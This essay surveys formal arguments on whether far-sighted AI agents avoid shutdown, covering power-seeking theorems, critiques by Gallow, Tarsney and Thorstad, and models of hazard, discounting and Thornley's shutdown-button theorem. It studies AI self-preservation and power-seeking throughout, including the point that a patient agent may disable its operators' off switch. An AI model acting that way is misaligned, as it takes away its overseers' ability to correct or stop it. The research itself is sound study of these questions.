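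Blackwell's theorem applies to one goal at a time and doesn't by itself imply either survival or shutdown. If shutdown is the best permanent state for some goal, a patient enough agent with that goal shuts down, and making it more patient doesn't change that. The theorem also assumes a finite decision process, and its guarantee can fail with infinitely many states. A weaker version holds when the agent can't fully observe its situation. *Blackwell Optimality in Markov Decision Processes with Partial Observation*, by Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille, proves that for any small margin, a single strategy comes within that margin of the optimum for every γ close enough to 1.

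### Power, options and detours

The word "power" in the title of Turner and colleagues' paper has an exact meaning too. They define the power of a state as how well the agent can do from there on average across goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) × the average over goals of [V(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here V(s, γ) is the best discounted value the agent can get from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which the formula subtracts because the agent cannot control it. The factor in front stops the measure from growing without bound as γ approaches 1. In the hub example with uniform rewards, the hub has a power of 0.9 and shutdown has a power of 0.5 at every γ.

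Under Turner and colleagues' measure, shutdown has power well above zero because an agent whose goal happens to reward shutdown does well there, whereas Cannell's empowerment is zero there. When Turner and colleagues compared the two measures, they found that theirs always has a limit as the horizon grows, but empowerment may not. In one small environment, empowerment depends on whether one looks ahead an even or an odd number of steps, so it keeps switching between values as the horizon grows. This is a problem for any argument that relies on empowerment at an infinite horizon.

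Moving to a state with more power isn't always optimal for more goals. In another of their examples, the agent can go north to a state with a power of 3/4, or north-east to a state with a power of 2/3. Going north-east is still optimal for two thirds of the reward functions, because for most goals the more powerful state is a detour. Power is an average of how well the agent can do on each goal, so large gains on a minority of goals can raise a state's power without making the move there optimal for most goals. This difference matters for Cannell's formula, which replaces maximising value with maximising power.

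Some of the results hold at every discount factor, not only in the limit. Suppose every option the agent has after one action has an exact copy, with the same timing, among its options after another. Then, under mild conditions, the action that leaves more options tends to be optimal, whether γ is 0.1 or 0.999. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot in a room with a vase. Breaking the vase removes options and adds none, so leaving it intact for the moment is optimal for most goals. The hub example doesn't qualify, because the agent starts receiving the permanent reward for shutdown a step earlier than it would for any of the nine alternatives. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that few environments have such exact symmetry, so the results for the long-run average matter more in practice.

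### Taking resources from places that don't matter

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, studied the related question of whether an agent will take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about. Their model divides the universe into regions. The agent acts in each region, and some actions require resources while others produce them. The agent decides when to halt, and its utility is the sum of the values it places on the regions' final states. Delay doesn't reduce its utility, so in this sense it is perfectly patient.

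Suppose the agent is indifferent to one region. If it can extract resources there without a lasting loss, and those resources allow a better result elsewhere than it could otherwise reach, then every optimal strategy includes an action in that region that yields resources. The same holds if the agent cares about the region to a limited degree, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds Δ, the most that the region's state could matter to it.

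A toy universe made of bits illustrates this. The agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1. Burning a bit destroys it and yields one unit of energy, which the agent can spend to flip another bit. If it doesn't care about a region of ten bits, and at least ten bits elsewhere are still 0, every optimal strategy burns at least nine of the ten. If it does care about the region, it may still burn many of the bits there, and it leaves at most one of them at 0.

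The theorems concern resources, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their model handles self-preservation "only crudely". One could add a rule that the agent loses all effective actions if certain regions enter certain states. An agent with work left to do would then usually have reason to prevent those states. But because only the final state of the universe counts in their model, this survival drive would end when the work was done, unlike the drive that an endless stream of rewards produces.

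### What the theorems assume

Turner and colleagues' theorems describe optimal policies, so they assume that the agent knows its environment and finds the best plan in it. An appendix to their paper gives an example where this assumption matters. If the agent turns left, half of the available actions lead to one permanent state and half to another. If it turns right, it has an astronomical number of actions, and all but two of them lead to the same permanent state. Those two each lead to a different one. By the theorems, the right branch offers more power because it contains three permanent states and the left contains two. But a real agent that learned by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two special actions, so for practical purposes the left branch gives it more power. Turner and colleagues compare this to a lottery, in which some policy picks the winning ticket but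 it seems wrong to say that the buyer has the power to win.

The same problem can weaken the survival drive in the hub example. If a patient agent knows how to reach only one of the nine permanent states, it avoids shutdown in half of the draws instead of nine tenths.

Another assumption is that shutdown gets its reward in the same way as every other state. Shuffling treats a goal that puts the highest reward on shutdown as no less likely than one that puts it on the library, but designers don't choose goals by shuffling rewards. In the hub example with uniform rewards, if a designer adds 0.5 to shutdown's reward, the share of goals for which a patient agent avoids shutdown falls from 90% to about 40%. A bonus of 1 brings it to zero. A designer could just as easily set shutdown's reward to zero instead, which would raise the share to 100%. Turner and colleagues concede that people usually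 try to specify good reward functions and that some arrangements of rewards may be more likely than others, but they reply that it may still be hard to specify a reward function that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

The count also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. If the agent could choose between ten distinguishable ways of being off, each permanent and with its own random reward, then a patient agent would choose one of them in 10 out of 19 draws. Under the theorem, shutdown would now be the more likely choice, because the set of shutdown states would contain a copy of the nine alternatives. Most models represent shutdown as a single state, which is sensible if the ways of being off don't differ in anything the agent cares about. Attaching rewards to whole histories instead of states would change the count again.

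Irregular randomness can also keep the main theorem from applying, because the theorem requires one set of long-run patterns to contain an exact copy of another. If one branch splits 50/50 between two rooms and the other splits 51/49 between two different rooms, no swap of states makes them match. Turner and colleagues expected "almost similar" sets to behave in much the same way, but left the proof to others.

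They also conjectured, but did not prove, that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They said that they did not yet formally understand when seeking power takes power away from others. They cautioned that many real tasks are only partly observable, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents would seek power. Philosophers have made related points, including Thorstad in *What power seeking theorems do not show*. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that results with substantial assumptions about goals or environments can give the general thesis only limited support.

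### From optimal agents to trained ones

A few years later, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) returned to the assumption of optimality in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. They observed that the real world is not fully observable and that trained agents need not be even approximately optimal. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the warning in slightly milder words.

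Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with a looser condition they call retargetability. A decision-making method is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice from one set of options to another. Optimal planning is retargetable in many environments, and so are various cruder methods. Turner and Tadepalli applied the idea to several models of decision-making and reasoned about what trained agents would do in the video game Montezuma's Revenge.

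Their theorem also gives a lower bound on how many more goals lead to one option than to another. Suppose that n different shuffles each turn any goal that leads to option A into one that leads to option B, and that no two shuffles ever produce the same new goal. Then at least n times as many goals in each orbit lead to B as to A. In the hub example, swapping shutdown's reward with that of each of the nine other permanent states gives nine such shuffles, so for a patient agent with distinct rewards the ratio is nine to one. This partly answers a question that Turner and colleagues had left open, whether an environment with a million such symmetries produces stronger incentives than an environment with one.

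Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, used this theorem to ask how training affects the argument. The goals an agent learns in training are not random, since training rewards some behaviour and discourages the rest. But training only tests an agent in the situations it meets, and many goals may lead to the same actions there and different actions elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramar call these goals the training-compatible set. In the game CoinRun, for example, other researchers trained an agent with the coin always at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

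Now suppose that a trained agent is in a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others don't. It can't reach any state from training, and all rewards are zero or more. Unlike in the hub example, the agent receives the shutdown reward once and nothing after that. It may also be able to reach recurrent states, which it can return to again and again. Krakovna and Kramar require that the discounted number of visits the agent can make to such a state be greater than 1.

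If shutdown is optimal for some goal, its single reward must be larger than the reward in any recurrent state that passes this test, since otherwise repeated visits to that state would be worth more. Swapping the two rewards gives a new goal under which the agent can collect the larger reward more than once, so shutdown is no longer optimal. The new goal is still compatible with training because the swap affects only states that the agent never saw in training. With n recurrent states that pass the test, at least n/(n+1) of the training-compatible goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

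The horizon affects the result through n. A permanent state that the agent enters on its first step passes the test at any γ above 0. If the agent needs more steps to get there, discounting reduces the weight of its visits. At γ = 0.9, a permanent state passes if it is at most 21 further steps away, and at γ = 0.99 the limit is 458. As γ approaches 1, every reachable recurrent state eventually passes, so the guaranteed share rises with γ.

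It makes a large difference whether shutdown gives its reward once or at every step forever. If shutdown in the hub example gave its reward once and all rewards were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, at least 90% of goals would avoid it once γ exceeded one half, because γ/(1−γ) is then greater than 1. The actual share would keep rising towards 100% as γ approached 1, as in the 100-or-1 choice. When shutdown gives its reward forever, the share never exceeds 90%, however close γ is to 1.

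Krakovna and Kramar state that they assume the agent learns a goal and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible set. They hoped later work would relax such conditions. The requirement that the new situation be cut off from everything in training is especially important for survival because it covers the shutdown state itself. If the agent had encountered shutdown during training and been rewarded for shutting down when told to, swapping shutdown's reward with another could produce a goal that no longer fits what the agent learned. The pairing of goals would then fail, and the theorem would give no reason to expect that agent to resist shutdown.

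## The case that random goals give little reason to expect survival

In the hub example, nine in ten random goals led a patient agent to avoid shutdown. Several philosophers accept the mathematics behind results like this but doubt that they predict much about how an agent would behave. They question how goals should be drawn at random, which choices the agent faces, and whether a drive to survive would be strong enough to matter.

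### Useful means and pursued means

Bostrom moved from the claim that survival would help agents achieve most goals to the claim that many agents would pursue it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow distinguishes these claims. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might fail. Whether a means is worth pursuing depends on its costs, its chances of success and the alternatives.

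Some people reply that acquiring resources and technology would have little downside for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply already assumes something about the agent's desires. For example, if an agent's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources has a downside because it delays the delivery.

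Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also asks how far agents would pursue power. Arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe need agents that would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad says he has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

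A survival drive can be much weaker than that. In the 100-or-1 choice at γ = 0.999, the agent gives up at most 1,000 units to continue, so it accepts shutdown if it counts the harm from resisting as a loss of 2,000. A longer horizon weakens this protection if the loss is fixed. But permanent disempowerment is a lasting harm, and if the evaluator counts it at every step, the loss grows with the horizon too.

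### Drawing desires at random

Gallow starts from complete ignorance about what an agent wants. He takes every way the world might go, from the beginning of time to the end, and gives each of these "worlds" a random number for how well it satisfies the agent. The random draws meet three main conditions. Every world has the same expected value, μ. Values above and below μ are equally likely. The values of some worlds give no information about the values of the others.

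These worlds include the agent's own choices and what happens to it, so a world where the agent is switched off differs from one where it stays on and does nothing. The agent may prefer either. Gallow calls choices of this kind "grand world" decisions and thinks they are the right ones to study because real agents face them.

The expected utility of an act A is the sum of D(W) × P(W given A) over all worlds W, where D(W) is the number for that world. For two acts A and B, the difference in expected utility is

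the sum over all worlds of [P(W given A) − P(W given B)] × [D(W) − μ].

Each term is as likely to be positive as negative by any given amount, and the terms are independent, so the same is true of their sum. A random agent is therefore as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. In a one-off choice between staying on and shutting down, the probability that it chooses to stay on is exactly one half.

With three or more acts, the odds of choosing each one can differ. Suppose the values of worlds follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. An act that leads to one world for certain has an expected utility with standard deviation σ. If an act leads to two worlds with equal probability, averaging them reduces this to about 0.71σ. The more predictable act is therefore more often the best of the three, and also more often the worst. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent chooses the three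 acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. He also proves that each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being chosen, which is 25% for three.

Gallow doubts that this preference for predictable acts favours survival. If the agent is novel and disruptive, keeping it alive may leave more to chance than ending it.

A one-off choice can't show any effect of the horizon, because the agent has no later steps to plan for. Gallow's first condition also excludes the mechanism behind the 100-or-1 result. Under that condition, a world in which the agent runs for a million years has the same expected value as one in which it stops today, so rewards can't accumulate.

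### A game of Russian roulette

Random agents show another tendency when they make choices in sequence. In a game that Gallow calls "Take or Wait?", an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. If there are ten prizes, a random agent takes the first only when it likes that prize best, so, as in the hub example, it waits with probability 9/10. If taking the first prize meant shutting down, the odds of survival under Gallow's own assumptions would be nine to one.

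Gallow accepts that random agents tend to keep choices open, but he denies that this amounts to self-preservation. In his counterexample, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which kills it with probability 1/6. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. He argues that a random agent is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

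He gives no figures, but they follow from his assumptions if values are normally distributed. Let S be the value of stopping at once. With only one round available, the agent plays if

(5/6)R + (1/6)D > S,

where R is the value of playing and surviving and D is the value of playing and dying. This happens half the time. With two rounds available, the agent has three plans:

- Stop at once, worth S.
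- Play once and stop, worth (5/6)R₁ + (1/6)D₁.
- Play twice, worth (25/36)R₂ + (5/36)D₂ + (1/6)D₁.

Stopping at once is best in 36% of draws, so the agent plays in the other 64%. It plays in about 70% of draws with three rounds, and the figure levels off at about 75% with no limit on rounds. The agent plays because most of its possible futures come after the first round.

Gallow distinguishes agents that commit to a plan at the start from agents that reconsider at each step, and he expects the second kind to play less often. But if the odds are fixed and nobody is predicting the agent's choices, the plan with the highest expected utility is still the best one after every round, so the figures above apply to both kinds.

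Gallow's example depends on an unusual arrangement in which the safe option ends the agent's choices and the dangerous one leads to more. If the safe option instead leads to a choice between two futures, and roulette offers only one round, the agent takes the safe option in 68% of draws. Shutdown usually reverses Gallow's arrangement, because the agent makes no choices afterwards.

Gallow concludes that we should not think an agent with random desires is more likely than not to promote its own survival. His results support the narrower claim that in some decisions such an agent is no more likely to preserve itself than not, and he says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions an agent might face. When the choice is between permanent shutdown and a future with many further choices, the tendency he finds for such agents to keep choices open favours survival.

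### Whole plans and first actions

When Gallow posted a draft on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that none of his models included actions like those on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring technology, which puts an agent in a better position to pursue its goals later. The commenter proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers that runs for a million steps. The agent can make small edits to the numbers immediately, or first improve its technology and then make larger edits. The commenter expected most random goals to favour improving the technology early.

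Gallow replied that he had set out to prove things about every decision, not a particular one. He also saw two opposing tendencies, and had no idea which was stronger: plans that start by gaining power are more numerous, but they may leave more to chance. The commenter then removed both tendencies by assuming a deterministic world with a constant number of available actions. The commenter also pointed out a gap in the argument, since even odds between any two complete plans do not imply even odds between first actions.

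A small example shows that the commenter is right. A marker starts at 0 on a line, and an agent has three steps. In the first step, the agent can move the marker one place left or right, or improve its tools. In each of the other two, it moves the marker left or right, by ten places if it has improved its tools and by one place if it hasn't. The agent's goal is equally likely to be getting the marker as far left as possible or as far right as possible.

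If two plans leave the marker in different places, each is equally likely to be the better one, because one leaves it further left and the other further right. Yet the agent always starts by improving its tools, since this lets it move the marker 20 places instead of 3.

The result changes if, as in Gallow's approach, each possible history gets an independent value from the same distribution. There are twelve histories, four for each first action, so improving the tools is the best first action in a third of draws, as often as moving left or right. Larger moves don't help when the agent's attitude to one position is unrelated to its attitude to the next.

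The reply therefore exposes a real gap in Gallow's inference, but the proposed model also depends on similar outcomes having similar values. Other commenters objected to the independence condition because they thought agents will usually value similar worlds similarly. One thought the idea of a "randomly selected goal" was arbitrary, and suggested that the only non-arbitrary distribution of goals is the one that actual training methods produce.

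The conclusion about survival depends less on this dispute than the conclusion about technology does. Suppose the agent can also shut down at the start, which leaves the marker at 0. If it wants the marker far to one side, it never shuts down. If the value of each history is drawn independently, it shuts down in one case out of thirteen. The agent tends to stay on in both versions because shutting down allows only one history, while staying on allows twelve.

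### What a living agent could do anyway

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* avoids the independence condition. He considers finite decision trees, in which an agent's choices and chance events lead to one of a fixed set of outcomes. The agent's utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that stays the same when any outcomes exchange utilities. He excludes agents indifferent to everything, and he doesn't assume that agents add up rewards over time.

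Tarsney calls a probability distribution over outcomes a lottery. In his sense, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes this precise in three ways.

| How the stronger position compares with the weaker | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| It allows every lottery that the weaker one allows, and others too | More likely to choose the stronger position |
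| Every lottery that the weaker one allows lies strictly inside its range | Almost certain to choose the stronger position |
| It allows a copy of the weaker one's lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, and others too | At least as likely to choose the stronger position |

A dead agent has no further effect, so only one lottery is available to it. A living agent could produce roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, and it can usually do other things too. Tarsney concludes that survival is a convergent instrumental goal, typically in the strong sense given in the middle row of the table.

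Suppose there are three outcomes, each with probability 1/3 if the agent is dead. While alive, the agent can shift 10 percentage points of probability from any outcome to any other. If it values the outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0, death has an expected value of 0.5 and survival 0.6. The agent would accept almost a one-in-six risk of the worst outcome to avoid being shut down, since 5/6 × 0.6 = 0.5.

The argument works only if the outcomes don't specify whether the agent is alive. In Gallow's grand worlds, being alive and idle is a different outcome from being dead, so a living agent can't reproduce death's lottery by doing nothing. The relabelling result can still apply, but it guarantees only that survival is at least as likely as death. Gallow's even odds are therefore the minimum for survival in such choices, and extra options can raise them.

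Tarsney himself notes that real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, so one option rarely leaves open everything that another does. He proves that if all random agents tend to pursue power under some definition, that definition can't rank every pair of options. In many situations, then, knowing that power is a convergent goal doesn't help predict what an agent will do. He expects it to help more when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

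His symmetry condition also rules out a preference like the one in the marker example, because swapping the utilities of two positions would break the pattern of nearby positions having similar values. Dropping independence therefore doesn't by itself make random goals resemble ordinary ones.

### Dreamland and swapped values

Thorstad questions whether counting goals predicts behaviour at all, concentrating on the theorems of Turner and colleagues. He first objects that these theorems concern avoiding shutdown, while the argument for catastrophe depends on agents setting out to disempower humanity. This is a fair objection to that argument, but it does not count against a survival drive.

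Thorstad's next objection does concern survival: splitting shutdown into more states can reverse the count. He replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of rooms that the agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. In the hub example, a patient agent would choose a 91-room Dreamland in 91% of draws and one of the nine alternatives in the other 9%.

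Thorstad offers defenders of the theorems two replies, both awkward. They can accept the result, in which case designers could prevent resistance to shutdown by building a Dreamland. Or they can say that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting rooms are much alike and value them about equally. If the 91 rooms always share a single reward, the share of draws in which a patient agent chooses Dreamland falls from 91% to 10%. But if similarity matters, the nine alternatives must be checked for it too. If they also share a single reward, a patient agent avoids Dreamland in only half of the draws.

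Finally, Thorstad objects that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show what the agent will do. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements in which he would commit a crime, but doesn't make him much more likely to commit one.

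The objection applies to the nine-in-ten figure and, less strongly, to Krakovna and Kramar's result, which still assumes that the agent's goal is picked at random from those that fit its training. Thorstad thinks capable agents with reasonably good training data would reliably learn not to harm people.

His evidence for this is weaker than his criticism. He asked GPT-4o whether, as a superintelligent computer told to cure cancer as fast as possible, it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said it would not, on moral grounds. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do when acting on its own. He also discusses cases in which training produced the wrong goal, including an agent trained to open chests that learned to collect keys instead. He argues that many such cases involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the failure a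 catastrophe would require.

The 2026 paper reworks an argument from Thorstad's 2024 working paper, which listed five challenges to power-seeking theorems. The newer paper keeps two of them: the gap between avoiding shutdown and disempowering humanity, and the possibility of simple technical fixes. It adds the objection about swapped values and a critique of informal arguments from misaligned goals, and drops a long discussion of Benson-Tilsen and Soares.

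According to that discussion, how much the agent cares about each region in the toy universe of bits is an input to the model. If designers give the region where humans live a high weight, the same theorems predict that the agent will bring resources into it. Another objection in the working paper is that such models treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to respond to reasons against doing so.

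### Goals, options and the length of the future

None of these sceptical models isolates the effect of a longer horizon. The game with daily prizes can last longer, but an extra day matters only because it adds another prize. Tarsney's trees are finite, and the agent values only their final outcomes. The theorem that Thorstad uses for Dreamland holds at every discount factor, so it doesn't depend on how patient the agent is.

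A variation on the 100-or-1 choice includes all the disputed assumptions. An agent can take a one-time reward of L and end, scoring zero afterwards, or continue for T steps in one of several ways, each with its own reward per step. L is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, each reward per step is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and all are independent. The agent continues if T times the best reward per step is more than L.

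| Steps T | Share that continues, with one way to continue | Share that continues, with nine ways |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51% |
| 10 | 50% | 56% |
| 100 | 50% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 50% | 99.8% |

When there is only one way to continue, a longer horizon changes which random goals favour survival but not how many do, because half of all random rewards are negative. When there are nine ways, a far-sighted agent favours survival if at least one of them has a positive reward. Most random goals therefore favour survival only when the agent has both a long future and more than one way to continue.

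The figures also depend on the distribution of goals. Suppose training lowers the average reward for each of the nine ways from 0 to −3, perhaps by teaching the agent to dislike running without permission. The share that continues then falls from about 49% at one step to 10% at 100 steps and 1% at 10,000, so a longer horizon makes survival less likely.

The sceptics and the theorem-provers disagree mainly about which assumptions to make in a calculation like this. Turner and colleagues treat every rearrangement of rewards alike, Gallow gives each complete history an independent value, and Thorstad thinks that neither approach describes what training would produce. The survival theorems assume that staying on leads to more distinct futures than shutdown does, while Gallow does not assume that agents usually face such choices. Only the theorem-provers let the horizon grow without limit. Gallow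 and Tarsney give each finished history or outcome a single value, which leaves open how an agent would weigh a reward that continues at every step.

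## How patient the evaluator must be, and how safe its world

Nothing threatens the agent in the 100-or-1 choice, so continuing is always the better option if the evaluator is patient enough. Few real agents are this safe. Suppose instead that the agent faces a hazard rate of h per step.

Let V be the value of continuing. The agent receives 1 unit now, reaches the next step with probability 1−h, and then has the same prospects again, discounted by γ. So

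V = 1 + γ(1−h)V, which gives V = 1/(1−γ(1−h)).

With a hazard of 0.02, continuing is worth 33.6 units at γ = 0.99 and 47.7 at γ = 0.999. With no discounting, it is worth 50, which is also the number of steps the agent can expect to last. More patience cannot raise the value above 50, so the agent accepts the 100 units and ends.

| Hazard per step | Upper limit on the value of continuing | Discount factor above which the agent refuses 100 |
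|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.990 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.991 |
| 0.005 | 200 | 0.995 |
| 0.009 | 111 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 100 | None |
| 0.02 | 50 | None |

When an agent chooses between a lump of L units and r units per step, a discount factor below 1 can make it continue only if the hazard is below r/L. The reason is that in Blackwell's formula, g/(1−γ) + b, a lasting hazard sets the long-run average g to zero and leaves only the one-off gain b. If continuing gives a one-off gain of about 50 and the lump is 100, the agent takes the lump.

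Growth can undo this. If the stream grows by 3% per step, its expected value per step rises despite a 2% hazard, because 1.03 × 0.98 is about 1.009. The expected total then has no upper limit, and the agent refuses the 100 units once γ is above about 0.981.

### Why a hazard works like a discount rate

Economists have long treated the risk of death as a reason to discount. *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (2011) traces the point to Irving Fisher, who observed that death may come before a future reward does. The standard model is that of Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*. It weights the utility of consumption at each age t by two numbers:

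weight at age t = s(t) × α(t),

where s(t) is the probability of still being alive and α(t) is the person's own discounting of the future. With a constant hazard and a constant discount factor, s(t) is (1−h)ᵗ and α(t) is γᵗ. The weight is then [γ(1−h)]ᵗ, which is the expression behind the table. Bommier (2007), in *Mortality, Time Preference and Life-Cycle Models*, gives the same result in terms of rates: in Yaari's model, the rate at which a person discounts is the mortality rate plus the rate of time preference.

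An evaluator with a discount factor of γ = 0.98 in a perfectly safe world ranks streams of reward exactly as a perfectly patient evaluator (γ = 1) does when there is a 2% chance of death at each step. This holds only if the end state is worth zero, because discounting shrinks all later reward, including any that comes after death, while death removes only what the agent would have received alive.

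It also requires an evaluator that simply adds up rewards. Bommier proposed an alternative in which a person values φ(total), where the total is undiscounted lifetime utility and φ is a curve that flattens as the total grows. This person has no built-in preference for earlier rewards, but the risk of death makes them more impatient than the mortality rate alone would, because consuming early guards against a life that is both short and poor.

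Suppose φ is the square root for the 100-or-1 agent. A certain 100 units then scores 10. The uncertain stream matches that score on average only if the agent can expect to last at least about 127 steps, which requires a hazard below roughly 0.8% per step. An agent that just adds up units would continue at any hazard under 1%. An evaluator that dislikes risk to its total therefore needs a safer world before it prefers to continue.

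Bommier showed that the two models can fit the same behaviour almost perfectly as long as mortality stays the same. Their predictions differ when mortality changes. This matters when inferring an agent's patience from its behaviour, because an agent that looks impatient in a dangerous environment may be very patient in a safe one.

### When the agent can buy safety

So far the hazard has been outside the agent's control. Now suppose the agent can maintain a shield that uses up half a unit per step and lowers the hazard from 2% to 0.2%. With the shield, continuing is worth

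0.5/(1 − 0.998γ),

which approaches 250 as γ approaches 1. The agent now refuses the 100 units once γ exceeds about 0.997. At discount factors between about 0.984 and 0.997, it would choose the shield if it had to continue, but it would rather take the 100 and end. Below 0.984 it wouldn't bother with the shield at all.

Permanent safety is worth far more than temporary safety. For a perfectly patient agent, permanently cutting the hazard from 2% to 0.1% raises the value of the future from 50 units to 1,000, a gain of 950. Removing the 2% hazard for a single step gains 1 unit, because it averts a 2% chance of losing a future worth 50. The permanent cut is worth less to a less patient agent, about 57 units at γ = 0.99 and about 1.4 at γ = 0.9.

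A dangerous world therefore weakens a survival drive only as long as the agent can't make it less dangerous. Once it can, a patient agent has reason to put resources into protection. This is a problem for the agent's operators if they are part of the hazard. An agent that expects them to switch it off soon may see little point in refusing a one-off gain, but if it finds a way to disable the switch, the same evaluator may favour disabling it.

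### Clark's fishery

Resource economics has a similar threshold, derived independently. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark analysed when a sole owner of a fish stock or other renewable resource would profit by harvesting it to extinction. The owner isn't trying to stay alive and values the stock only as a source of future harvests.

In a simple version of the model, the stock x grows by

0.05 × x × (1 − x/K)

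per year, where K is the most that the environment can support. A small stock grows at nearly 5% a year and a full one doesn't grow at all. Harvesting costs nothing, the price is constant and the owner can harvest as fast as they like. Leaving one more tonne in the water pays if it adds more to yearly growth than the discount rate δ requires. The owner therefore reduces the stock until the extra growth from one more tonne equals δ:

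0.05 × (1 − 2x/K) = δ, or x/K = ½ × (1 − δ/0.05).

| Discount rate | Share of K that the owner keeps | Yearly harvest, as a share of K | Value of a full stock, relative to selling it all now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 1.25% | No finite total |
| 1% | 40% | 1.2% | 1.80 |
| 3% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.07 |
| 4% | 10% | 0.45% | 1.01 |
| 5% or more | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |

The owner sells all the fish if the interest rate is at least 5%, the growth rate of a small stock, because money in the bank then grows at least as fast as the fish. Just below that rate, the stock survives but contributes very little. At 3%, keeping a fifth of the stock is worth only 7% more than selling it all, and keeping half is worth less.

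Even a perfectly patient owner wouldn't preserve the whole fish stock, because the stock yields the largest harvest at half its maximum size. A far-sighted evaluator may likewise preserve a source of value only at the size that serves the evaluator best. As before, hazard adds to the discount rate. An owner who discounts at 3% and has a 2% yearly risk of losing the fishing licence acts as if the rate were 5%, and so catches all the fish.

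The clean threshold holds only if benefits rise in proportion to the harvest. Cropper, Lee and Pannu (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, considered benefits that don't, for instance because a large catch lowers the price. A discount rate above the growth rate then makes extinction optimal only if the initial stock is small. With a large enough stock, the owner may do better by spreading out the harvest and preserving the resource.

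A low discount rate doesn't guarantee survival either. Some populations shrink to nothing once they fall below a minimum size. *A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) proves that if the population is only slightly above that minimum, and harvesting below it is still profitable, extinction can be the better plan even at a low discount rate. The population grows so slowly near the minimum that the owner would have to wait a very long time for a worthwhile harvest.

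As with the lump of units, the result depends on whether one fixes the discount rate or the stock first. For any positive discount rate, some stock is small enough to make extinction optimal. But for any given stock above the minimum, a low enough discount rate makes waiting worthwhile, provided a steady harvest eventually turns a profit.

### Thornley's theorem on patience

Clark's owner conserves nothing unless the discount rate is below 5%. Thornley's theorem on patience applies to much less patient agents, which look only a step or two ahead, and it doesn't extend the horizon to infinity.

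Thornley describes a future by the utility the agent gets at each step and by the step at which somebody presses its shutdown button, if anybody does. The agent's preferences must meet four conditions:

- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is on offer.
- Its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z.
- They are complete, so for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
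- It is indifferent between futures with the same utilities at every step and the same time of shutdown.

The last condition is that the agent is patient. Take a future A in which the agent keeps running. Let A⁺ be the same future, but with e units less at an early step and a larger gain at a later one, and let A⁻ be A with e units more at an early step and a larger loss later. A patient agent prefers A⁺ to A and A to A⁻.

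Now let B be a future that matches A until the later step, when the agent shuts down. By completeness, the agent either likes A at least as much as B or prefers B. In the first case it prefers A⁺ to B, so it will give up e units early on for a future without shutdown. In the second it prefers B to A⁻, so it will forgo e units early on to have the shutdown happen. Either way, the agent will give up units to control the button. The more patient it is, the more it will give up early on to secure a given later gain or avoid a given later loss.

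Thornley illustrates this with an agent that discovers facts. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and regards a step with no discoveries as no better than being off. It will then give up the 50 facts to stay on and discover the 101. An agent that discounts exponentially has this preference if its γ is above about 0.495, which is very impatient by the standards of the table above. At γ = 0.9, it would give up as many as 90 facts at the first step to discover 101 at the second.

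The agent's sacrifice in this proof both prevents the shutdown and gains it extra utility later. The theorem therefore doesn't establish that an agent will sacrifice anything for survival alone. In the example, the agent makes the sacrifice to get the 101 facts, and staying on is only a means to that end. A general hazard doesn't remove the incentive to prevent shutdown, because the theorem concerns a shutdown at one particular step. An agent that expects to break down next month can still have reason to prevent a shutdown today.

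Thornley considered making agents impatient by giving higher rewards for earlier results. For an agent that earns 1 unit per step at γ = 0.9, an endless future is worth only 10 units, so it wouldn't interfere with its shutdown button if doing so would lose it more than 10. But an impatient agent is also less useful, and the designer must be sure that interfering always loses the agent more than it gains. That is hard if the agent might come across a chance to earn 1,000 units per step.

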